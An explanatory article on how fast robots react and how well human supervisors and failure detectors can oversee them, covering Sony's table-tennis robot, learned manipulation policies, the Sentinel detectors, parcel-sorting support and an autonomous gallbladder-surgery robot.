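In the April matches, Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who scored eight between them from theirs, according to Sony AI (2026). Ace's serves run open-loop, so those points came from planning and racket control rather than quick reactions. Its low latency did help with balls that clipped the net and suddenly changed course.

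Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers matches from February to April 2026. By then, the team had cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms, installed stronger motors in two joints and trained a larger policy. Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once. It won all its matches against Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world, and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th. It lost two of three matches to Ryuzaki and all its matches to Ono. Mukai and colleagues report wins against eight of nine professionals, perhaps because Shiomi appears twice in the list of results.

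These results come from the robot's developer, and five of the nine sets of matches were internal tests without external umpires. The opponents were also new to Ace, and Dürr acknowledged that professionals are good at finding weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to the robot, told Sony that Ace returned a complex spin serve with complex spin, but returned a simple serve with a simpler ball that was easier to attack. Professionals might find more such patterns if they played Ace every week.

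### What kept the players safe

A racket of about 180 g moving at 22 m/s has 44 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 80 times that of a 2.7 g ball at 20 m/s, and the moving arm adds more. Glasses can protect a player's eyes from the ball, but the larger danger is being within reach of the arm.

At first, people who played against Ace wore helmets, pads and glasses. Spranger said the team could remove some of this equipment as it validated the robot and "safety certification" came through. He did not name the certificate, so it is hard to judge which failures it covered. Torrente and colleagues state that the matches "posed no risk to the players", but this too is the developers' own assessment.

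The team kept one simple protection even in official matches. Mukai and colleagues say that Sony prohibited players from changing ends or entering the robot's side, although under the normal rules players change ends between games and may run round the table to reach a ball. The prohibition keeps people out of most of the area that the arm can reach, however fast it moves. The net is a possible weak point, since the racket can reach it and a player may lean over the table to return a short ball.

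Ace can complete a full swing, there and back, in 0.8 s. In the pilot by Helander and colleagues, men who were waiting for an arm to go wrong took between 0.25 and 0.40 s to press a button. A bystander beside the court who was just as quick would press a stop button around the middle of the swing or later, and the arm would still have to brake. If the racket was about to hit someone's hand, the press would almost certainly come too late.

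The bystander would also struggle to recognise a dangerous swing, because every hard shot is sudden and violent and the bystander would have only a fraction of a second to judge it. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer can tell two kinds of event apart. Here it would be low, so any threshold for pressing the button would lead to many missed dangerous swings, many needless stops, or both.

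A stop button could still help with problems that last longer than one stroke. The bystander could stop the robot if a player walked round the table, if a part came loose or if the arm kept hitting the table. If a player came too close, a protective stop might act sooner than the bystander, because the cameras can track the player's body as well as the ball, as Torrente and colleagues mention.

People usually make up for slow reactions by anticipating what will happen, and Ace's opponents found this difficult. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to the robot in December 2025, said it was very hard to predict. In comments that Dunham reported for Reuters, she said it was impossible to sense which shots it disliked or struggled with "because you can't read its reactions". Hirano said after her match, "I have no idea what it's thinking". She also noticed that Ace moves into position, stops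 and only then hits the ball, which gives little indication of where the shot will go.

Some of this unpredictability is deliberate. Before each shot, a separate part of the system chooses one of several skills, such as aiming left with topspin, so that opponents cannot learn a pattern. A safety supervisor would have an easier job than Taira in one respect, because they would only need to predict whether the arm would endanger someone, not where the ball was going. But they could not expect hesitation or a worried look to warn them of a problem. A tablet beside the court shows whether Ace is preparing or ready to play, which helps between points but not during a rally.

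### Sharing a board with a robot hand

Yamakawa, Matsui and Ishikawa (2021), in *Development of a Real-Time Human-Robot Collaborative System*, had a person and a robot hold the same object, whereas in table tennis the two stay on opposite sides of a net. The researchers' laboratory had already used fast cameras and a fast robot hand to win every game of rock-paper-scissors against people. In the new task, a person held one end of a 22 cm board and a three-fingered robot hand held the other. The person moved the board freely while the robot kept it level. They then lowered it together so that a fixed steel peg went through a hole in the middle.

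The control loop repeats these steps 1,000 times a second:

1. A camera photographs the board, which has a reflective marker at each corner.
2. A computer finds the four markers and calculates the board's position and tilt from them.
3. The controller works out how the fingers and wrist must bend to bring the board level.
4. The motors push the joints towards those angles.

For the last step, the controller uses a common rule:

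torque = k_p · e + k_d · ė

Here e is the error, the difference between the desired and actual angle of a joint, and ė is how fast the error is changing. The gain k_p determines how hard the motor pushes to remove the error. The gain k_d provides damping, which keeps the joint from overshooting.

Yamakawa and colleagues calculated a latency of 3 ms, with one millisecond each for taking and processing the image, sending the result and controlling the hand. To see why such a delay can make the board shake, suppose the controller uses an error that is T seconds old. For a short delay, the old error is roughly e − T·ė, so the rule becomes approximately

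torque ≈ k_p · e + (k_d − k_p · T) · ė

The delay therefore reduces the damping. When k_p · T is larger than k_d, the damping becomes negative and each correction adds to the swing. Yamakawa and colleagues reached the same limit with a formal stability test:

T < k_d / k_p

With a delay of 3 ms, k_d must be more than 0.003 times k_p. With a person's delay of 230 ms, the minimum k_d for the same k_p would be about 77 times as large, and that much damping would make the hand sluggish.

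Even a stable hand lags slightly behind the person. Yamakawa and colleagues considered someone moving their end up and down by 50 mm in each direction, five times a second. At its fastest, that end moves at

2π × 50 mm × 5 per second ≈ 1,570 mm/s

One end of the 220 mm board travels 4.7 mm in the 3 ms before the other end starts to follow, which tilts the board by about 0.021 radian, or 1.2 degrees. The researchers put the error from the camera's measurements at only 0.004 radian.

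In the experiment, the hand kept the tilt within 0.03 radian, or about 1.8 degrees, while the person moved the board quickly and at random. This is close to what the calculation predicts.

The experiment also compared frame rates from 50 to 1,000 images a second. At 50 images a second, the same calculation gives a latency of 22 ms and a tilt of about 9 degrees. The measured tilt increased much less than this because the person had slowed down without realising it. The motor commands reached their maximum at 50 and 100 images a second but stayed below half of it at high frame rates.

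This unconscious adjustment complicates any test of a robot that works with people. If Yamakawa and colleagues had measured only the tilt, the slow version would have looked almost as good as the fast one, because the person made up for the robot's delay by moving more cautiously. A factory could make that mistake if it judged a robot only by its errors and did not check how its workers had changed their movements.

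### From a level board to a tight hole

Getting the board onto the peg required more precision. The hole was 12.70 mm wide and the peg 12.65 mm, which leaves a gap of 0.025 mm on each side when the peg is centred. Yamakawa and colleagues calculated that the peg would avoid touching the hole only if the board tilted by less than 0.005 radian, or 0.29 degrees. The 0.03 radian from the levelling test was six times that limit.

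The tilt was even larger during the insertion, at around 0.1 radian. A rigid, upright peg would not fit through the board at that angle. The peg may have tilted with the board, since only a magnet held it in place, or the measurement may have been off. Either way, the experiment does not show that the robot kept the board level enough to avoid contact.

The board jammed when a person tried to pull it off the peg alone. With the robot hand following at the other end, the person could move the board up and down smoothly, even with the peg in the hole. The researchers presented this as a demonstration and gave no success rate, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the pair could repeat it.

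The person in this experiment decides where and when the board moves, and the robot corrects the tilt. This division of work is sensible because a person is too slow to do the robot's part, but it does not make the person a supervisor. Their hands are occupied, and they depend on the robot to respond correctly. A finger joint of the robot hand can close through 180 degrees in a tenth of a second, so if it moved the wrong way, it could finish the movement before the person began to let go.

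### The preparation behind the speed

Both robots react quickly because they need to measure only a few things in a space that people have prepared for them. On Sony's court, fixed cameras are synchronised with the motors, and the ball has a known size and colour. The software can predict the ball's flight with a physical model that Sony refined over several years. A general-purpose policy in a kitchen or workshop has to deal with unfamiliar objects without a dozen cameras around each one.

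Humanoid robots need this preparation too. The humanoids that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 had no cameras of their own. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that they relied on ten motion-capture cameras mounted around the table.

The Tokyo hand works with flat objects that have a marker on each corner, and it needs suitable lighting and careful calibration. To process each image within a millisecond, the software converts it to black and white so that only the markers stand out, then searches a small area around each one. If the person's sleeve covered a marker, the controller would be unable to calculate the tilt. If someone else put a finger between the board and the peg, the camera would photograph it 1,000 times a second, but the software would discard it as background.

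## Learned manipulation policies and the detectors that call a person when they fail

Unlike Ace and the Tokyo hand, a household robot that clears a table has to recognise unfamiliar objects, interpret an instruction such as "put the bowls away" and work out where to place its fingers. Many developers now use vision-language-action models for this, which are policies that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it to move a robot using recordings of people steering robots.

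The models are large, which makes them slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a model with 3 billion parameters that needs 46 ms to process its input before it begins to generate a movement. A model with 7 billion parameters took 321 ms per output, even after being optimised for speed. A robot that waited that long for each command would receive about three commands per second. Developers avoid this by adding a smaller, faster network, generating many movements at once, or both.

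### A slow network for goals and fast ones for movement

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, divides the work among three networks, which it describes in *Introducing Helix 02*. System 2 interprets the scene and turns an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter" into numbers that represent a goal. System 1 combines these numbers with readings from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot balanced and turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure gives no rate for System 2 and describes it only as slow.

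This arrangement lets the robot do fine work with two hands without waiting for System 2. In Figure's videos, it holds a bottle in one hand and unscrews the cap with the other, takes a single pill out of an organiser and pushes 5 ml out of a syringe. Cameras in its palms show objects that its hands hide from the head camera, and its fingertip sensors detect forces as small as the weight of three grams. Another video shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. Figure does not say how many attempts failed, so the videos do not show how reliable the robot is.

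System 1 issues commands at 200 Hz, but Figure publishes no end-to-end latency. If the cameras took 30 images a second, System 1 would issue six or seven commands for each new image.

A supervisor has a better chance of catching a mistake by System 2 than one by the faster networks. Carrying bowls to the wrong counter, for example, takes several seconds. If System 1 closes the fingers too hard on a glass, the supervisor sees the mistake only after the glass has broken.

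Figure tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, and succeeded in 56% of trials. An otherwise identical policy that had not first learned from Figure's large set of recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. Someone has to notice every failure, but the other 44% of trials may therefore include dangerous failures, which are urgent, and harmless ones, such as a badly folded towel, which are not.

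### One second of movement from one image

The π0.5 policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence outputs actions in chunks of 50. The robot carries out 50 actions a second, so each chunk covers one second. In the usual method, which Black and colleagues used for comparison, the robot carries out 25 of these actions, then stops while the computer calculates a new chunk from a new image. The calculation takes 76 ms and the network connection adds 10 to 20 ms, for a total of about 90 ms.

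Suppose a glass starts to slip just after the camera has taken an image. The computer spends 90 ms on a chunk that does not take the slip into account, and the robot then carries out half of it. Only after that does the policy receive a new image, and it needs another 90 ms to respond:

90 ms + 25 × 20 ms + 90 ms = 680 ms

If the robot carried out all 50 actions, the total would be 1,180 ms. A robot that issues 50 commands a second can therefore take three to five times as long as a person to respond to what its cameras show. Its motor loops still react within milliseconds, but they only keep the joints on the planned path. The true delay is somewhat longer, because the calculation leaves out the time the camera takes to deliver an image, as does the definition of inference delay in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026).

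Carrying out fewer actions from each chunk would shorten the delay but could make the movement jerky. In an example from Black and colleagues, one chunk takes an arm over an obstacle and the next takes it underneath. Either path would work, but an arm that switches halfway has to change direction violently. Averaging the two chunks makes the change gentler but may steer the arm into the obstacle.

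### Calculating the next chunk during the current one

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, removes the pauses without letting the plan jump. It works as follows:

1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, the computer takes the latest image and starts to calculate the next one.
2. It estimates from recent delays how many actions the robot will complete in the meantime.
3. It copies those actions from the old chunk to the start of the new one, because the robot is certain to carry them out.
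4. It generates the rest of the new chunk to fit both the copied actions and the new image.
5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

Step 4 resembles inpainting, in which software fills in a missing part of a photograph to match what surrounds it. The policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a plausible movement in five steps. At each step, real-time chunking also pulls the result towards the old chunk. The strength of the pull on action i, counting from 0, is

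W_i = 1 for i < d

W_i = c_i · (e^c_i − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, with c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s

H is the length of the chunk, s is the number of actions the robot carries out between the start of one calculation and the next, and d is the delay, measured in actions. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the pull is 1 for the first six actions, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and zero from the twenty-sixth on. The policy therefore cannot change its actions for the next 120 ms, but it can almost freely revise the actions planned for half a second from now.

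The same symbols give the longest time between an event and the first action that takes it into account. If the event happens just after an image, the next image comes s actions later and the response d actions after that:

longest response time = (s + d) × 20 ms

This is 620 ms with s = 25. The value of s cannot be smaller than d, because each calculation has to finish before the next one starts. With s = d = 6, the response takes up to 240 ms, which is close to a person's reaction time.

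Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks. The robot struck a match and lit a candle, plugged in both ends of an Ethernet cable, made a bed, put dishes in a sink and folded laundry in two ways. The tests took 28 hours of robot time, with ten trials per task for each method and delay. The researchers added 100 or 200 ms to the normal delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. They scored each method by how much of a task it completed per unit of time.

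Real-time chunking scored as well with the added delays as without them, while the method that paused between chunks got steadily worse. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with an added delay because the arms shook hard enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also had a clear advantage in lighting the candle, the only task the robot could not retry.

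This is good evidence that the method keeps movement smooth despite a slow model, although the developers tested it themselves. It doesn't show that the robot reacts quickly to surprises, since cables and laundry mostly stay where they are. With 200 ms of added delay, about 16 actions were already fixed whenever a calculation began, so a new image could not change anything for 320 ms. *FutureRTC* (2026) attributes the jumps between chunks to this same gap between the time of the policy's latest information and the time it is planning for.

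Physical Intelligence has since cut the average latency from 135 to 108 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, trained the newer π0.6 policy to continue from actions that were already fixed, so the computer no longer had to calculate the pull toward them during operation. The robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso about as fast and as successfully as with the original method. The training covered delays of up to 200 ms, a limit the developers had to choose in advance. Because the model ran on a remote server, a slow connection could exceed that limit.

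### How overlapping chunks reveal erratic behaviour

Software can check 50 planned actions every second, which is too many for a human supervisor to study. Christopher Agia developed a failure detector called Sentinel with colleagues at Stanford and describes it in his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Sentinel uses one detector for robots that behave erratically and another for robots that move steadily but get no closer to finishing the task.

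The detector for erratic behaviour relies on the overlap between chunks. If a policy plans 50 actions and the robot carries out 25 before the next plan, the two plans overlap by half a second. They usually agree when the robot is doing well but often conflict when it is about to fail.

Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may choose left at one moment and right at the next purely by chance. Sentinel therefore has the policy generate a batch of possible chunks each time and compares the batches. If both batches split evenly between left and right, nothing has changed, even if two individual chunks differ. The policy has switched plans if nearly all the chunks go left in one batch and right in the next.

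Sentinel calculates a statistical distance D between the parts of the two batches that cover the same moments. It adds up these distances over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

The detector raises an alarm when the sum, η, exceeds a threshold. Using a sum lets it catch a robot that constantly jitters slightly as well as one that suddenly changes direction. Agia set the threshold from successful runs alone, at the level that 95% of them stayed below, so the developers did not have to collect examples of failure, which could be dangerous or expensive to produce.

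Agia proves that this kind of threshold limits false alarms to a chosen rate, provided the new runs resemble the ones used to set it. With fewer runs, the lowest rate it can guarantee is higher. Agia set the threshold from ten successful runs on a real robot. Even if the threshold were the highest of their ten scores, an eleventh run of the same kind would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding it. The proof gives no minimum rate for detecting failures.

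Real-time chunking might weaken this detector because it deliberately makes each new chunk agree with the last. A small distance between chunks would then be partly a result of that adjustment. Developers who wanted to use both would probably have to generate an extra batch of chunks without the adjustment, and running a slow model leaves little computing power for that.

### Why a second detector watches for stalled tasks

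A robot that smoothly puts a cup in the wrong place, or stands still with its gripper open, produces chunks that agree with each other. In simulated tests with mostly this kind of failure, comparing chunks detected only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. The model also receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, which helps it tell a slow robot from a stuck one. It must reason step by step and then classify the run as normal or failing.

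Agia used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so current models might do better. When GPT-4o was given only a single image of robots closing a box, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones. With the video, it wrongly flagged 9% of successful runs.

The table shows results from two tasks. Two mobile robots closed a box in simulation, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The failures in the box task were erratic.

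| Detector | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms in successful runs | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chunks | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

Sentinel detected 93% of failures in the simulated tests with stalled or misdirected robots, but the second detector raised the false-alarm rate in those tests by 7 percentage points. The chair tests included only ten successes and ten failures. Sentinel detected all ten failures, but that does not show that it would rarely miss one. A detector that misses a quarter of failures would still detect ten in a row about 6% of the time.

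In the chair task, Sentinel raised its alarm an average of 9.6 seconds into the run. Agia measured from the start of the run, not from the first sign of trouble, so the figure cannot be compared with a person's reaction time. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia considers this delay acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help, and leaves the urgent cases to the comparison of chunks.

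### Better robots and worse alarms

The effect of a 13% false-alarm rate on a supervisor depends on how often the robot fails. In the box task, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Sentinel caught every failure in both cases, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of the successful runs with familiar boxes and 10% of those with unfamiliar sizes. The table below shows how many alarms these rates would produce in 100 runs. Its last row is hypothetical.

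| Policy | Real failures | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar boxes, 41% success | 59 | 4 | 6% |
| Familiar boxes, 91% success | 9 | 13 | 59% |
| A better policy, 99% success | 1 | 14 | 93% |

The detector hardly changes from row to row, but the share of needless alarms rises as the policy improves. Nearly every alarm is worth answering with the poor policy, while 14 out of 15 are needless with the best one. A supervisor of the best policy may start to dismiss alarms after a glance, as the model by Helander and colleagues predicts for rare dangers. Developers can raise Sentinel's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more failures or detect them later.

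### What an alarm can do in a tenth of a second

Faster failure detectors usually have less information about the task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews both fast and slow detectors. RC-NF, a fast detector, learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. It signals an unusual movement in less than 100 ms, and the robot can then return to an earlier position or make a new plan. Monitors that use a vision-language model to reason about the cause of a failure make about one assessment per second. They can recognise that a robot has misunderstood its instructions, but Li and colleagues warn that they are too slow to prevent a fast collision.

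A falling glass shows what these rates mean in practice. Once it leaves the robot's fingers, it falls a distance of

½ · g · t²

where g is 9.81 m/s². After 100 ms it has fallen 5 cm. If the alarm sounds then and a person needs another 230 ms to react, the glass has fallen 53 cm before the person even begins to move. It hits the floor from a 90 cm worktop after 0.43 s, so a monitor that runs once a second would most likely report a broken glass.

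Calling a person is pointless when a glass is slipping from a robot's grip, however good the detector is. The robot has to feel the slip and tighten its grip by itself, or people have to give it plastic cups instead. The same applies when a learned surgical policy starts to cut in the wrong place or a robot hand squeezes a person's finger. For some of these dangers, developers can use a safety filter, which changes a command before it reaches the motors.

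The robot's situation after an alarm matters as much as the type of failure. If a parcel is stuck at the edge of a bin, the arm is already in a safe state because it can hold still without endangering anyone, and a half-minute delay only wastes time. An arm that stalls while holding a pan over a hot stove is not in a safe state, although a detector would classify the two failures as the same kind.

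### One person for many parcel-sorting arms

Parcel sorting suits remote supervision because most failures can wait for a person to respond. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, sells sorting arms with this kind of support. When the software cannot decide how to pick up a parcel, a remote worker looks at the camera image and indicates where to grip. The arm then picks up the parcel by itself. Because the worker does not steer the arm, a slow connection does little harm.

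One person can help many arms this way, but the time until help arrives then depends on how many other arms need it. Suppose each arm attempts 600 picks an hour and asks for help with 1% of them, and each request takes a person 15 seconds. An arm then needs 90 seconds of attention per hour, and 30 arms keep one person busy for 45 minutes of it. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait before the person turns to a new one is approximately

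wait = ρ · S / (2 · (1 − ρ))

where S is the time per request and ρ is the share of time the person is busy. For 30 arms, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is about 23 seconds. Adding six arms raises ρ to 0.9 and triples the wait to 68 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: an employer who gives a supervisor a few more robots to save money can make the response much slower. False alarms have the same effect, since each one also takes up the supervisor's time.

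### What a supervisor has to grasp before taking over

A remote supervisor who answers an alarm usually has not seen what led to it. They first have to find out what the robot is holding, what it was trying to do, and whether it chose the wrong action or carried out the right one badly. They also need to know what the robot will do when they let it continue. A vision-language model could save them some time by explaining why it raised the alarm, but a wrong explanation might lead them to look for the wrong fault.

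*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) reports two experiments on how people cope with such faults. The same 13 people took part in both, and most were experienced video-game players. Each participant used a camera view and a hand-held controller to have a remote arm put three coloured objects into matching boxes, which took six actions. Under manual control, participants steered the arm throughout. Under shared control, they steered it close to an object or box and the robot did the precise grasping or placing. Under supervisory control, the robot did everything and participants confirmed or corrected its actions.

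In the first experiment, the robot made no mistakes:

| Average result | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload as rated by participants | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Time spent looking at the targets and camera views | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Twelve of the 13 participants preferred supervisory control, but supervising a reliable robot made them less attentive within minutes. They looked at the task less than half the time and mostly kept their arms in a relaxed position, which left them less ready to take over.

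In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues made the robot fail in one to three of the six actions. It either went for the wrong object or box, or chose correctly but missed the grasp or the placement. Participants failed to complete the task correctly in 7 of 78 trials under supervisory control and in 5 of 78 under shared control. This difference is too small to favour either method. Some participants said shared control kept them more engaged and made errors easier to notice.

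Correcting the wrong choices generally took longer arm movements and more physical work than correcting the missed grasps, and 12 of the 13 participants were more willing to use the automation if its errors were missed grasps. This fits the remote desk in parcel sorting, where a person can correct a grip with a single indication, whereas undoing a wrong decision may require taking the object back out of a box and working out what should have happened.

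When asked which they would prefer if the robot often failed, five participants chose manual control and five still chose supervisory control. Some found switching between the two tedious. A supervisor may therefore keep an unreliable robot running because correcting it is less work than controlling it manually, even when its errors are dangerous enough to justify taking over.

The results from Lin and colleagues give an idea of how long a correction takes, although they did not time the handover itself. Manual control took about 19 seconds per action, compared with 7 seconds when the robot worked alone, and these participants had practised, were already holding the controller and knew the task. Someone switching from another robot needs more time to understand the scene. A handover that involves steering by hand is therefore likely to take tens of seconds, whereas a single decision, such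 as where to grip a parcel, can be much quicker.

The experiments were also easier for the supervisor than many real jobs. Participants knew to expect errors, and the robot failed in at least one action out of six. They could correct a grasp or placement until they confirmed it, so the robot effectively waited for them. The results provide little evidence about supervisors who have watched a reliable robot for three hours, or about those whose robot does not wait.

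### Corrections as training data

A supervisor's corrections can also make future alarms rarer, because developers can record them and use them to train the policy. Corrections are useful for imitation learning because skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. When a robot drifts slightly off course, it enters a situation that the recordings do not cover, makes a larger error and drifts further.

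A policy that can recover from errors spends much less time off course. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step of a ten-second task with 500 steps. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 107 steps off course. If it recovers within ten steps, the average is about 5. The chance of a first error is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from recovery. Corrections teach a policy to recover because they start from the situations its own actions lead to.

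Physical Intelligence trained a policy on demonstrations, the policy's own attempts and corrections by people who take over during a run. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) reported in *A VLA That Learns from Experience* that this training more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The tasks included building boxes and making espresso. Because the training combined corrections with reinforcement learning, the results do not show how much the corrections alone contributed.

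A policy can also learn unwanted behavior from corrections. Xue and colleagues attributed one robot's tendency to get stuck before grasping to pauses by human demonstrators, and a supervisor who has just taken over is likely to hesitate too. The recording also contains the robot's mistake. A robot running at 50 Hz carries out 11 more actions during a reaction time of 230 ms, and developers have to keep these out of the examples the policy is meant to imitate. Another part of Agia's dissertation traces which demonstrations lead a policy to succeed or fail, so that developers can remove the harmful ones.

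People's reaction time also limits the corrections they can make. A supervisor can show a robot how to put down a badly held glass and pick it up again, but not how to tighten its fingers in the first 20 ms of a slip, because the supervisor would need ten times as long to react. The robot has to learn that response from its own touch sensors, in simulation or by trial and error, and people can only judge the result.

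## Autonomous gallbladder surgery under supervision

A surgeon cannot undo a cut, whereas a remote worker who chooses a bad grip on a parcel can let the arm try again. To remove a gallbladder, surgeons must cut two thin tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. They close each tube with small clips, then cut between the clips. If they cut the wrong tube or a clip slips off, bile or blood can leak into the abdomen. They usually do this by keyhole surgery, inserting long instruments and a camera, called an endoscope, through small openings.

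In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot did the clipping and cutting by itself on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The team, from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, used a da Vinci robot, whose arms a surgeon normally steers from a console. SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, shows its choice of step in words, which gives a supervisor more to check than most learned policies do.

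### One policy names the step, another makes the movement

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, describes how the two levels work together:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level policy takes the five most recent endoscope images.
2. It names the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
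3. The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the low-level policy.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists. It plans about two seconds of movement, which the robot carries out in action chunks.

Both policies learned by imitation. According to the project page for *SRT-H*, the team recorded about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the person steering the robot deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the instruments, then showed how to recover.

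### Eight gallbladders, 17 steps each

The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders. It corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once in one run and overshoots its target in another, and a gripper fails to catch the gallbladder. Each time, the high-level policy issues a corrective instruction and the robot tries again.

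Nobody steered the robot during these trials, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutting tool, which is normally a nurse's job.

Eight successes are encouraging, but too few to show that the robot would rarely fail. Long procedures also demand very reliable steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing all of them is

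p¹⁷

At 98% per step, this is only 71%. A robot needs about 99.7% per step to complete 95% of procedures.

The team also compared the robot with an expert surgeon. The robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took nearly 41% longer. To let both work on the same tissue, the team modified the robot's instruments so that they performed the motions without clipping or cutting. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whose clips would have held better.

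The high-level policy predicted the correct next step 97% of the time and the correct corrective instruction, from 18 kinds of movement, 70% of the time. It produces an output every three seconds, so at 97% accuracy it would get the step wrong about once every 100 seconds. Most of these errors probably did no harm because a new instruction soon followed. Three seconds is soon enough to correct an instrument that is still approaching a tube, but scissors can close long before the next instruction.

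### What the named step leaves out

A surgeon who sees the words "cut left tube" can object if the second clip is not yet in place. They can also correct a clip applier they see heading for both tubes. The team wants surgeons to be able to object or correct the robot by speaking to it.

But these words leave most of the movement open. "Place second clip on left tube" does not specify where on the tube the clip should go, at what angle, or how hard the other arm should pull on the gallbladder meanwhile. A corrective instruction gives a direction but no distance. The low-level policy settles these details in plans that the surgeon cannot read. The detail gap is that the surgeon can approve the right step but still be unable to judge how the robot will carry it out.

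*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical policies in computer-generated video, counts a first clip as successful if the left arm pulls the gallbladder, the applier closes around the duct, the clip stays on when the applier opens, and the left arm finally "slightly lowers the tension". Anyone can check the clip in the image. The change in tension is harder to judge, because "slightly" is not defined by a number and an image shows force only indirectly, through how far the tissue stretches.

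In September 2026, Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, announced European clearance for force feedback on its newest model (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). The feedback helps a surgeon whose hands are on the controls. A supervisor who isn't holding the controls would need a force display or an alarm instead.

The table sets out how these problems would look to a supervising surgeon.

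| Problem | What the surgeon can check | Latest useful moment to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, such as cutting before clipping | The named step and the clips in the image | Before the scissors reach the tube |
| Wrong tube, or both tubes at once | The direction of the instrument | While its jaws are still open |
| Too much pull on the gallbladder | Stretching, but not the force itself | Before the tissue tears, which may be sudden |
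| Blades a millimetre or two off | Little, if the instrument hides the tissue behind it | Before the blades close |

### What dead tissue cannot show

A gallbladder outside the body does not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not been trained on tissue that looked like this. But the dye only changed the colour of the scene and did not well up from a cut and cover the tube that the robot needed to clip next, as blood can. The test also cannot show whether a clip would hold against blood pressure, so a clip that would leak in a patient could count as a success.

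Breathing would make the robot's plans go out of date. If each four-second breath moved the duct 5 mm to either side, the duct could travel 10 mm, from one extreme to the other, in the two seconds that the low-level policy plans ahead. The robot would have to predict this motion or use new images well before the two seconds were up.

Pausing would also be less safe in a living body. On a laboratory bench, the robot can wait indefinitely for a new clip, but if an artery is bleeding, waiting is unsafe and someone has to take over quickly with a poor view.

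Robots that relied less on learning had already operated on living animals. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sutured soft tissue in live animals under supervision, and in 2022 its developers reported keyhole suturing of the small bowel in pigs. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes the stitches in the earlier work as more consistent than those of human surgeons. STAR relied on a special endoscope, fluorescent markers on the tissue and a sequence of actions hand-written by engineers. SRT-H needs no markers and learned from ordinary video, but it has not operated on a living body.

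*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes an experiment in which a surgeon at a console controlled a humanoid robot as it removed gallbladders from two live pigs. No clip applier was available to fit the robot, so people used conventional keyhole instruments to clip the duct and tie off the artery, steps that SRT-H had performed on dead tissue.

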